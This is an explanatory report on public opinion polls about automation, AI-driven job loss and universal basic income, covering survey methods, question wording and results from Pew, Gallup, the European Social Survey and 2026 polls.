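# Public opinion polls on automation, universal basic income and wanting to keep working

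## What the polls ask and how to read them

Pollsters who study automation and income ask people three main questions: how they feel about machines doing most of the jobs that humans do now, whether government should pay a universal basic income, and whether they would keep working if they no longer needed the money. A universal basic income (basic income, for short) is a regular cash payment to every adult, regardless of employment or earnings. The answers to these questions bear on how the public weighs a secure income against having a job.

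The oldest question is whether people would keep working if they didn't need the money. Researchers put it to Americans in the 1950s to learn what work meant to them beyond the wage. Pollsters usually begin by asking people to imagine a lottery win or an inheritance large enough to live on, so it is commonly called the lottery question.

Pollsters asked many more questions about machines after 2013, when Oxford University researchers estimated that 47% of American employment was at some risk of computerisation. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) cites that estimate as background to a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. The survey asked people to react to a future in which robots and computers can do most human jobs.

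The idea of a basic income is older than polling about it. Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen at adulthood in 1797, and Martin Luther King and Milton Friedman both backed related schemes in the 1960s. Stanford University's *What is Basic Income?* attributes the American revival mainly to fear of automation. It dates the revival to around 2016, when a former union president and a former labour secretary wrote in favour of basic income and the start-up investor Y Combinator began a trial in Oakland. Switzerland held a national referendum on a monthly payment of 2,500 francs the same year, according to USC Schaeffer, a policy centre at the University of Southern California.

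The questions about machines and basic income grew out of the same worry, but the lottery question did not. It was written about a person who is free to leave a job that still exists, whereas automation may take the job away from someone who would rather keep it.

### What counts as a basic income

*About basic income*, published by the educational charity Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, not to households, without a means test or work requirement. The definition doesn't specify the amount, how it would be funded or which existing benefits, if any, it would replace. Two people who both favour "a basic income" may therefore have different schemes in mind.

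A hypothetical cashier who earns $24,000 a year would fare differently under each policy. With a basic income of $12,000, the cashier would have $36,000 before any new tax, and would still have $12,000 after quitting. A means-tested benefit shrinks as other income rises. If it starts at $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the cashier would get nothing while working, because earning $24,000 reduces the benefit by $12,000. A payment for displaced workers would go to the cashier only if a self-service till replaced them, not if they quit. A publicly funded job would pay the cashier wages for different work. This is a work-based policy, meaning one that responds to job loss with work instead of cash alone. The term also covers retraining and legal limits on automation.

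Governments do not always follow these distinctions. Ontario ran a pilot under the name "Basic Income" that paid a single person up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year, minus half of any earnings, so the payment reached zero when earnings reached $33,978. Couples had a joint maximum. According to an explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE), such payments were neither individual nor unconditional, and the pilot did not test a basic income.

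The phrase "guaranteed income" is even more ambiguous. Its plain meaning is that nobody's income falls below a set level, but Stanford University uses it for cash given to chosen residents, typically those below an income threshold. In a 2020 question reprinted in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Pew used it as another name for a universal basic income, which every adult citizen would receive, working or not, at roughly $1,000 a month. Other pollsters use the phrase for payments only to people who lose their jobs. Because the label is used so differently, readers have to check who would get the money.

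A person can favour a basic income and still want a job, because workers receive the payment too. A cashier might welcome an extra $12,000 a year and never think of leaving. Someone else might plan to stop work after a lottery win yet oppose a basic income because they think too many others would stop working. The lottery question also doesn't measure what people would do under a basic income of ordinary size. It is about having enough money to live on, perhaps in comfort, and $1,000 a month is much less than most full-time workers earn.

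### Who answers

A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of millions if they are chosen at random, meaning that every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The European Social Survey interviews people face to face and accepts only random national samples, as Baranowski and Jabkowski (2021) explain in *Basic Income Support in Europe*.

Many American pollsters now use recruited panels instead. They draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random, invite the people they reach to join, and send members a series of online surveys. The pollster knows the chance of drawing an address, but not the chance that the person living there agrees to take part. Opt-in online samples involve no random draw. People join through advertisements or websites that reward them for filling in surveys, or sign up on their own.

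Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared the accuracy of three recruited panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. Pew first weighted the answers, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily until each sample resembled the population. The recruited panels missed the benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples missed them by 5.8.

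Some of the largest errors concerned work and income, which are central to this report. On average, the opt-in samples put the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week 12 points too low and the share receiving unemployment compensation 10 points too high. Suppose 60% of adults work, and 50% of workers and 70% of other adults support a policy. True support is 58%, but a sample with 12 points too few workers would put it at 60.4%, only 2.4 points too high. The shortage of workers doesn't matter when a pollster surveys only workers, but those who sign up for reward websites may differ from other workers in the attitude being studied.

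All three recruited panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who take part in civic life are also more willing to join a panel.

A newer worry is that chatbots fill in opt-in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by the survey company Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks those came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detector. The dispute is unresolved, and the extent of the problem may depend heavily on which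 supplier a pollster uses.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error measures how large that difference is likely to be. If each "favour" counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, and the true share in favour is p, then the variance of one answer is p(1 − p) and the variance of the average of n answers is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the latter is the standard error. In about 95% of samples, the share in favour is within 1.96 standard errors of the true share.

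The product p(1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and pollsters normally report the margin for that case. With 1,000 respondents:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.

In a poll of 1,000 people, a result of 58% suggests a true figure between 55% and 61%. Doubling the sample to 2,000 only reduces the margin to 2.2 points. The margin is much larger for subgroups. It is 6.9 points for 200 people within the 1,000, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. Weighting widens the margin further because a few people's answers then count for more of the total.

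Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, has an even wider margin of error. A sample that happens to include too many supporters probably also includes too few opponents, and the two errors add up. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a rule of thumb that the margin is about double the one for a single percentage. In a poll of 1,000 people with 52% in favour, 45% against and 3% undecided, net support is +7 with a margin of about 6 points, so the lead is only just larger than the margin. For a change in net support between two polls of this size, the margin rises to 8 points or more. Net support also hides how many people are undecided. Splits of 60 to 40 and 45 to 25 both give +20, but only the first shows majority support.

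All of this concerns only chance in who was sampled. It doesn't account for errors that arise when the pollster can't reach some people, when others decline to take part, when questions are confusing, or when respondents give answers that make them look good. That last problem may particularly affect the lottery question, if respondents feel that "I would keep working" is the respectable thing to say. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). AAPOR holds that nobody can measure a poll's total error.

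The margin-of-error formula isn't valid for opt-in samples, because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. Some firms instead publish a "credibility interval", which looks the same but rests on assumptions that are difficult to check. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR's verdict that reporting a margin of sampling error for such a sample is "misleading". An opt-in poll of 10,000 people may well be less accurate than a random sample of 1,000.

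### How the question shapes the answer

Wording can move a result by far more than 3 points. *Snowballing or wilting?* (2020), a review of past surveys that focuses on Britain and Finland, found that measured support for a basic income varies considerably and stressed the role of survey design. Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording by splitting a sample at random and giving each half a different version of the question. Since the halves are otherwise alike, a gap too large to be chance must come from the wording. The figures in the examples that follow are invented unless a source is named.

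A conditional question asks respondents to suppose that something has happened and then give an opinion. For example, half of a sample might read, "Should government pay every adult $1,000 a month?" The other half might read, "Suppose machines can do most jobs. Should government then pay every adult $1,000 a month?" If 45% favour the payment in the first version and 60% in the second, the 60% is a real result about an imagined future, and a newspaper that reports "60% want a basic income" has dropped the condition. Respondents may also interpret the premise differently. Machines that *can* do most jobs may not have taken them, so one person may picture mass unemployment and another a shorter week. Someone who thinks the premise is impossible can also say yes without committing to anything.

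Mentioning a policy's cost, by contrast, can reduce support for it. In a country with 10 million adults, a basic income of $12,000 a year costs $120 billion before any savings on other benefits. Someone whose taxes rise by $9,000 comes out $3,000 ahead, while someone whose taxes rise by $20,000 loses $8,000. A question that leaves out the tax makes the policy look like a $12,000 gain for both. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows how much mentioning a drawback can shift opinion, using an example on another subject. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

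Poll questions also differ in how much detail they give about a proposal. Under the European Social Survey's description of a basic income, reproduced in *The Past, Present and Future of European Welfare Attitudes* (Meuleman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), taxes would pay for the scheme and it would replace many other benefits. The description doesn't specify how much tax or which benefits. Researchers can vary such details to find out which ones matter. *Dimensions of controversy* (Gielens, 2023) describes experiments in which the benefit level, the funding and the eligibility rules change from one version of the proposal to the next.

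Pollsters sometimes show arguments before they ask for an answer, often because few respondents have thought about the policy. One group might read that a basic income would let people care for a sick parent, and another that it would pay healthy people to stay at home. If everyone reads one argument from each side, the two may not cancel out. *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income* (Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin, 2022) found in an American experiment that arguments against a basic income moved support more than arguments for it. Earlier questions can also influence answers, though less obviously than arguments do. A respondent who has just answered ten questions about robots and lost jobs will have unemployment in mind when asked about basic income.

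Support for a policy can look very different depending on whether a poll asks people to rate several policies separately or choose one. Suppose that 60% of a sample favour a basic income, 75% favour retraining and 80% favour limits on automation. These figures add up to more than 100% because most people favour more than one policy. If the same people then have to pick only one, 15% might pick the basic income, 35% retraining and 50% the limits. The same opinions can produce both results, because 60% is the share who find a basic income acceptable and 15% is the share who put it first. Campaigners for a basic income can therefore quote the first figure, and campaigners against it the second.

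Rincón García (2024), in *Who's in for no strings*, argues that research on basic income has often confused support for the policy with a preference for it over alternatives. Low-income and left-wing respondents tend to support a basic income, but they may want more redistribution of any kind. To separate the possibilities, Rincón García ran a conjoint experiment in Spain, in which respondents judge schemes whose features vary at random, and concluded that support for a basic income did not amount to a preference for it over means-tested help. However, asking people to choose forces them to rank policies that a government could adopt together, and a basic income that ranks last may still have majority support.

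## Pew's surveys on automation and AI at work

In May 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about a future in which machines can do most human jobs. The same people rated both a guaranteed income and a programme of publicly paid work as ways to respond.

Respondents first read a short description, which began, "New developments in robotics and computing are changing the nature of many jobs." They then read that machines mostly do routine, repetitive tasks today, but that more advanced ones "may be able to do most of the jobs" that humans do now. The description gave no date for this and did not mention unemployment, wages or prices.

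Smith and Anderson report that 24% of people had heard a lot about the idea, 61% a little and 14% nothing. Most (77%) thought it at least somewhat realistic, but only 20% thought it extremely realistic.

Far more people were worried about this future (72%) than enthusiastic (33%). Pew asked about the two feelings separately, and the figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents felt both. Only 25% were very worried. People who had heard a lot about the idea were much more enthusiastic than those who had heard nothing (47% versus 18%), but they were no less worried (76% versus 69%).

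Most respondents expected bad outcomes if machines could do many human jobs. 76% thought economic inequality would become much worse, and 64% thought people would have a hard time finding things to do with their lives. Only 25% expected the economy to create many new, well-paid jobs. Most also thought it unlikely that people would be able to focus less on work and more on what really matters to them, a freedom that supporters of a basic income often describe as one of its benefits.

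### Income, paid work and limits on machines

Pew asked whether people would favour each of four policies if machines could do many human jobs. The table gives percentages, and each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

| Policy | Favour | Strongly favour | Strongly oppose | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit machines mostly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs | 85 | 47 | 3 | 85 | 86 |
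| Let customers pay extra to deal with a human | 62 | 22 | 13 | 63 | 61 |
| Guaranteed income for all Americans that meets basic needs | 60 | 31 | 18 | 77 | 38 |
| National service programme that pays people for tasks, even if machines could do them faster or cheaper | 58 | 21 | 12 | 66 | 46 |

Support for the guaranteed income and the national service programme was almost equal, at 60% and 58%. The gap is within the survey's margin of error of 2.6 points, so it's unclear which was more popular. Respondents could favour both, and at least 18% must have done so, since the two figures add up to 118%. The overlap could be as high as 58%.

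Pew mentioned a drawback in its question about national service, that machines might do the work faster or cheaper, but its question about income left out the taxes that would pay for it. Paid work might have received more support than the income if Pew had mentioned the drawbacks of both policies or of neither, but the survey can't show whether that's true.

Despite the near-tie overall, Democrats favoured the income over national service by 11 points, while Republicans favoured national service over the income by 8. Among people with no more than a high school diploma, 69% favoured national service and 65% the income, compared with 45% and 52% of four-year college graduates. The people who usually have the weakest job prospects were the keenest on both policies and, if anything, leaned towards paid work.

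Pew did make people choose on two other questions. In the first, 50% said government would have an obligation to take care of displaced workers, even if that meant raising taxes substantially, while 49% said individuals would be responsible for their own financial well-being. Party mattered much more than education. Among Democrats, 65% chose government responsibility, compared with only 30% of Republicans, while 53% of people with a high school education or less and 45% of college graduates did so. The mention of taxes may not be the only reason support was lower than the 60% for a guaranteed income, since this question was also about displaced workers instead of all Americans and offered self-reliance as an alternative.

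In the other choice, 58% of respondents said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, while 41% said businesses are justified in automating if they get better work at lower cost. This time the parties nearly agreed, with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favour of limits. Views differed more by education: 70% of people with a high school diploma or less wanted limits, compared with 41% of college graduates.

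These answers cast doubt on how firm the 85% support for limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work was. That policy would be much stricter than a cap on job losses, yet 41% of the same sample thought businesses were justified in replacing workers, so at least a quarter of respondents must have endorsed both positions. Some may have heard the first question as a welcome offer to spare people from dangerous work and given little thought to the other machines the policy would rule out.

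### Whether the survey led its respondents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank, accused Pew of "leading the witness". According to ITIF's *I Object, Your Honor*, Pew planted the idea that robots could take most jobs and then asked people how they felt about it. ITIF also objected that Pew asked whether inequality would get much worse, instead of asking neutrally how it would change, and that Pew never asked whether cheaper goods would raise living standards.

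Smith and Anderson said they used scenarios to gauge ordinary people's opinions on a "complex and far-reaching topic". They wanted to know how people felt about a world in which machines compete with humans on a wide scale. Most respondents had heard only a little or nothing about the idea, so without a common description they might have pictured very different things, from factory robots to self-service tills.

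This is a good defence of the 72% figure if readers take it as a reaction to the scenario, not as the share of Americans who worried about robots day to day. The defence is weaker for the 77% who found the scenario realistic, because they had just read a polling organisation's account of how it might come about. ITIF is also right that "much worse" is a loaded way to ask about inequality. But respondents did not simply agree with whatever Pew suggested, since three-quarters rejected the idea that automation would create many new, well-paid jobs.

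ITIF's complaint about the choice of policies matters more for judging whether people would rather have a guaranteed income or work. Pew did not ask about retraining, or about using the tax revenue from a larger economy to cut income taxes or spend more on schools and infrastructure. ITIF guessed that more than 80% would want government to help displaced workers gain new skills. Because Pew's list left out retraining, approval of a guaranteed income doesn't show that people prefer it to retraining. Support for the income was also conditional on machines being able to do many human jobs. When Pew asked in 2020 without that condition, support was lower.

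### From robots to AI

Pew's later surveys are mainly about artificial intelligence. In its April 2025 report, Pew used surveys from 2024 to compare the views of the public with those of AI experts. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

Pew asked 3,488 adults the question again in June 2026, and 71% expected fewer jobs while 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. It rose only 3 points among people aged 50 to 64, which could be chance.

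The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in 2026. Expectations of job losses rose after 2024, but overall concern barely changed, except among adults under 30, whose share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

Other pollsters asked similar questions in 2026: YouGov (2026) in February, Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) in March, and CBS News/YouGov (2026) in May. The table compares their percentages with Pew's.

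| Poll | Month in 2026 | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | February | 63 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | 70 | 7 | 18 | 5 |
| CBS News/YouGov | May | 65 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| McClain and Park (Pew) | June | 71 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The share expecting fewer jobs is similar in all four polls, even though only Pew specified a 20-year period. In Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025), an earlier poll that offered only two answers, a similar share (67% of 1,542 adults) said AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates.

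The share expecting more jobs varies much more than the share expecting fewer, possibly because of how the polls treated unsure respondents. YouGov ran both the February and the May polls. In February, 18% gave none of the three main answers, but in May everyone gave one of them. The share expecting more jobs was 11 points higher in May, while the share expecting fewer was only 2 points higher. If the missing "unsure" option explains the difference, people who don't know what AI will do to jobs are not mostly pessimists reluctant to say so. However, the polls were three months apart, and changes in opinion or wording may explain some of the difference.

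The polls disagree about whether younger people are more pessimistic about jobs. CBS News (2026) reported that younger people were less likely to foresee job losses, and suggested that this was because they know AI better. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, observed that the people most familiar with AI were the least optimistic about the job market. Pew's results are closer to Quinnipiac's, as adults under 30 were ten percentage points more likely than those over 65 to expect fewer jobs. The evidence for pessimism among the young is stronger, because Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers and Pew recruits its panel at random, while YouGov, which conducted the CBS poll, pays volunteers to take surveys.

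Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. The news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online in October 2026, and *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the results as positive answers minus negative ones. The score was +10 for the statement that AI will lead to faster economic growth and −30.4 for the statement that it will create more jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, also describes optimism about scientific advances alongside concern about jobs. If people expect a richer country with fewer jobs, it matters more who should get the money, but neither poll shows that they want it paid out as a basic income. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten Americans wanted government to prioritise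 protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control. "Protecting workers" could mean protecting their incomes, their jobs or both.

The 2017 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable. The 72% in 2017 described how people felt about a scenario they had just read, whereas the 71% in 2026 is a prediction about AI over two decades. The fall from 25% who expected many new, well-paid jobs to 5% who expected more jobs is just as misleading, because someone who believes that machines will create many good jobs but destroy even more bad ones would count among the 25% but not the 5%. Axios's −30.4 is a net score, so it can't be compared with either percentage. Comparing answers to the same question over time, such as Pew's 20-year forecast, is safer.

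### Other people's jobs and one's own

In 2017, only 30% of American workers thought it likely that machines would do most of their own job within their lifetime, including 7% who thought it very likely. But 77% of adults thought this likely for fast food workers, and 65% for insurance claims processors. Of the seven occupations Pew asked about, respondents rated only nursing as safer than their own work. Workers in hospitality (42%) were more likely than those in education (18%) to think their own job was at risk.

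ITIF saw a "fundamental contradiction" between this and the 77% who found it realistic that machines could do most jobs. It also misreported the figure for workers' own jobs as 70%. In ITIF's view, people can easily imagine a machine doing a job they know little about, but are more sceptical about the job they know best. That may be true, but the two answers don't contradict each other, because the 77% were answering a question about what machines might be able to do one day, not about what will happen to a particular job within a lifetime.

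Pew also found this gap when it asked about AI. In a December 2022 survey reported in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Both questions used the same wording and covered the same period, so a difference in wording can't explain the gap.

Some workers may expect AI to change their job without taking it. In a July 2023 report, Pew estimated that 19% of American workers were in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning that AI could replace or assist with their most important activities. In information and technology, one of the more exposed industries, 32% of workers thought AI would help them more than it hurt them, and 11% thought the opposite. In Pew's February 2025 report on workers, 52% were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace,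 but 32% thought it would reduce their own job opportunities in the long run.

Between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls, the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. The gap between the two widened from 35 points to 40. Personal worry also rose on Gallup's annual question. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year.

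Pew asked in 2017 how likely the change was, and Quinnipiac asked in 2026 how concerned people were about it, so the 30% in both polls doesn't show that workers feel as safe as they did in 2017. A worker about to retire may think automation very likely and not be concerned, while a worker with a mortgage may think it unlikely but still dread it.

The gap could exist even if most workers are right about their own jobs. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. A better test of overconfidence would compare what people in an occupation expect for it with what everyone else expects. If nurses thought nursing jobs were much safer from AI than the public did, either the nurses would be too confident or the public would misunderstand nursing.

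Experience of automation seems to narrow the gap. In 2017, 6% of adults said they had lost a job, pay or hours because their employer had automated some of their work. Of those still working, 57% expected machines to take over their own job, compared with 28% of other workers. They were also more likely to strongly favour a universal income if machines took most jobs, by 45% to 30%. The group contained only about 250 people, which implies a margin of error of around 11 points. Its members were also more often young or on low incomes, which may explain some of their support for the income.

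## Support for a basic income in the United States and abroad

In autumn 2017, a few months after Pew's automation survey, Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans about a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. They mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of addresses, and 3,297 adults took part. In the results, released in 2018, 48% supported the idea and 52% did not.

Gallup called this policy a universal basic income but described it as a guaranteed minimum income for displaced workers. Under BIEN's definition it isn't a basic income, because people who keep their jobs wouldn't receive it.

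Gallup and Northeastern asked again in spring 2019, this time online, and added the United Kingdom and Canada. Gallup reported support of 43% in the United States, 77% in the United Kingdom and 75% in Canada. Under a new definition, government would give "every adult" a specific amount each year as income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. Some respondents may have pictured a payment to everyone, and others a payment to the unemployed.

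The American figure was 5 points lower than in 2017, a bigger difference than chance is likely to produce in samples of this size. Support may not have fallen, however, because the definition and the survey method both changed. The results by education also reversed. In 2017, people without a bachelor's degree were more supportive than graduates (51% versus 42%). In 2019, support was 54% among people with a bachelor's degree and 38% among those with no more than a high school education. Opinion rarely reverses like that in under two years, so the two surveys may have measured attitudes to different policies.

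Gallup also asked supporters whether they would pay higher taxes to fund the payment. Multiplying the percentage of adults who supported the policy by the percentage of supporters who would pay higher taxes gives the share of all adults who both supported it and were willing to pay for it.

| Survey | Support (%) | Supporters willing to pay higher taxes (%) | Both, as a share of all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
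| United States, 2017 | 48 | 46 | 22 |
| United States, 2019 | 43 | 75 | 32 |
| United Kingdom, 2019 | 77 | 53 | 41 |
| Canada, 2019 | 75 | 49 | 37 |

Britain's lead over the United States in support for a basic income falls from 34 percentage points to 9 when only supporters willing to pay for it themselves are counted. In 2019, about two-thirds of British and Canadian supporters and three-quarters of American ones said the companies that gain most from AI should pay more tax to fund it.

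### A payment of $1,000 a month

In a Pew survey in summer 2020, 45% of Americans favoured a federal payment of about $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, whether or not they work, and 54% opposed it (Gilberstadt, 2020, *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income*). The question did not mention automation. Three years earlier, 60% had favoured a guaranteed income if machines could do many human jobs.

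Strong opinion also shifted against the policy. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 71 July 2020 Final Topline* (2020) shows that 36% were strongly opposed, twice the share in 2017, while 23% were strongly in favour, down from 31%. Pew asked 5,501 people, so changes this large can't be due to chance.

One likely explanation is that the 2017 respondents had just read about machines that might do most jobs. A person could support a guaranteed income in that world but reject one in today's. The phrase "whether or not they work" may also have mattered, because it draws attention to people who could work but choose not to.

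The effect of the amount is harder to determine. The 2017 question described an income high enough to meet basic needs, whereas $12,000 a year was slightly below the official poverty line for someone living alone in 2020. Some people may have thought this was too little to live on, and others that it was more than taxpayers could afford.

Politics had changed too. Andrew Yang had made a basic income the main proposal of his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination, which may have put some Republicans off. But the government had also sent most adults a one-off payment of up to $1,200 that spring because of the pandemic, which may have made government cash payments seem more normal. Only a split-sample experiment could have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of events.

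In 2020, 66% of Democrats favoured a basic income and 78% of Republicans opposed it. Support also varied with income within each party. Among Republicans, it was 43% in lower-income households, 17% in middle-income households and 8% in upper-income households. The difference by age was even larger, with 67% of adults under 30 in favour, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over.

### Support across Europe

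In 2016 and 2017 the European Social Survey asked about a basic income in 23 countries, including Israel. Its question was much more detailed than Gallup's or Pew's. Meuleman and colleagues list the conditions that respondents read:

- Every month, the government pays everyone enough to cover essential living costs.
- The payment replaces many other social benefits.
- The aim is that nobody falls below a minimum standard of living.
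- The amount is the same for all, in work or not.
- People keep what they earn from work or other sources.
- Taxes pay for the scheme.

In the European Social Survey's *Europeans receptive to new welfare policy ideas*, support for a basic income ranged from 33.9% in Norway to 80.4% in Lithuania. It was also above 60% in Russia, Hungary, Israel, Slovenia and Portugal, and was lowest in Norway, Sweden and Switzerland.

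The range is narrower if people without an opinion count as non-supporters. Baranowski and Jabkowski, whose estimates for the two extremes are about a point lower, left out people who said "don't know" or refused to answer. They made up 16.8% of the sample in Lithuania and 4% in Norway. Including them would reduce support to about 66% in Lithuania and 32% in Norway, a gap of 34 points instead of 46.

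In Britain, Baranowski and Jabkowski put support at 53.8%, far below the 77% that Gallup found in 2019. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but the questions were also very different. Gallup's definition did not say that the payment would replace other benefits, and Gallup mentioned personal taxes only after people had said they supported the idea.

*Support for a Universal Basic Income* (Parolin and Siöland, 2019) found in the European data that young people, the unemployed, people on lower incomes and those on the political left were more likely to support a basic income. The differences were moderate. If half of people aged 35 to 55 supported it, the results imply that about 58% of otherwise similar people aged 15 to 24 would. Europeans over 65 were about as supportive as the middle-aged, unlike older Americans in Pew's survey. Trade union members were no more likely than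 other people to be in favour.

Parolin and Siöland also found that support tended to be higher in countries where government spends a smaller share of national income on social programmes. The correlation was −0.4, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It strengthened to −0.6 when they excluded Switzerland, where both spending and support were low. They call this a "demand-capacity paradox", because the countries where people most want a basic income seem least able to provide one.

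The condition about replacing other benefits may explain much of this. Swedes would have more to lose than Lithuanians because their existing benefits are more generous. Meuleman and colleagues similarly conclude that people welcome a basic income as an improvement on weak welfare systems, but not as a replacement for ones that work well. However, countries with low social spending also tend to be poorer and more unequal, and with only 23 countries it is hard to tell which of these factors matters most.

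Gallup suggested almost the opposite explanation for its own results, that people in Britain and Canada support a basic income more than Americans do because their countries have traditionally had stronger safety nets. Both explanations could be right, because people used to a generous welfare state may welcome an additional payment but resist one that replaces the benefits they already have.

The European Social Survey did not repeat the question in its next round, in 2018, so these results predate the pandemic and the spread of AI chatbots.

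### Two public votes

Swiss voters rejected a basic income in June 2016, with about 77% against and 23% in favour. According to Baranowski and Jabkowski, 35.9% of people interviewed in Switzerland for the European Social Survey after the referendum favoured the version of basic income described in the survey.

The 13-point gap between the survey and the referendum may come partly from who took part. The survey covered residents aged 15 and over of any nationality, while only adult citizens could vote in the referendum, and fewer than half of them did. The proposals also differed. The survey's scheme would be funded by taxes and replace many benefits. The referendum was on adding a basic income to the constitution and leaving parliament to decide the amount and the funding. The widely reported 2,500 francs a month was the campaigners' suggestion and was not in the amendment. Voters had also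 heard months of argument from both sides, including the government's advice to vote no, and their votes could have changed the law.

In October 2025, about 63% of Hamburg voters rejected a basic income trial that would have used the city's money to pay around 2,000 residents for three years. Very few voters would have received the payments. In an earlier European Social Survey, 45.8% of Germans favoured a scheme that would pay everyone. The Hamburg result is weak evidence about support for a permanent basic income, because a supporter of such a universal scheme might have thought a temporary trial wasteful, while a sceptic might have voted for the trial to see what happened.

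### Cash compared with training and jobs

Neither these votes nor the surveys above asked people to compare a basic income with other ways of helping workers. Polls that do so usually find more support for training and jobs than for a basic income.

In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive American polling organisation, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund four programmes. Support was 74% for training displaced workers, 74% for creating jobs, 70% for expanding unemployment insurance and 59% for a basic income. All four had the same source of funding, so that can't explain the 15-point gap between a basic income and the two job programmes. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, replied that a basic income was the only policy listed that would also help people who keep their jobs but earn less.

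Local officials in the United States were more negative about a basic income than the public was. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed them in 2022 and 2023 about a range of AI policies. A basic income was the only policy that a majority rejected, while 76% supported retraining.

The largest comparison is CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). CSAIP, an American organisation that develops and promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 ideas with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP reported the results as net support, so +40 means that 70% supported a policy and 30% opposed it.

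Net support was positive for 61 of the 79 policies and at least +40 for the top dozen. Labour-market and workforce policies had significantly more support than the other three groups (taxation, income support, and ownership and governance). CSAIP's commentary compares these groups without singling out a basic income, and an average for income support can't show how much support any one policy in that group had. The method may have put a basic income at a disadvantage, because Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin's experiment found that arguments against it moved opinion more than arguments for it.

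CSAIP chose the policies and has an interest in showing that the public wants government to act, so its count of 61 popular policies deserves some caution, although it says it does not endorse policies just because they are popular. It has less obvious reason to make training look more popular than cash.

Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* describes a survey of 6,000 people in the two countries. The researchers randomly gave each person scenarios in which either AI or the movement of work abroad disrupted the economy, then asked for views on possible responses. Retraining was the most popular response in both countries and across political parties, followed by tighter regulation and then wider safety nets, a broader category than a basic income. Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern, points out that retraining could mean teaching people to use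 AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less.

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked which approach government should prioritise to protect Americans from job losses caused by AI. In its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% of respondents chose creating good-paying jobs and 17% chose direct income support. Another 15% wanted no intervention and 14% were unsure. Job creation led income support among both Kamala Harris's voters (57% to 21%) and Donald Trump's (51% to 13%).

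However, one option offered "good-paying jobs" and the other offered money to meet "basic needs", so someone who cared only about income could reasonably pick the job. A better test would offer the same income with and without work.

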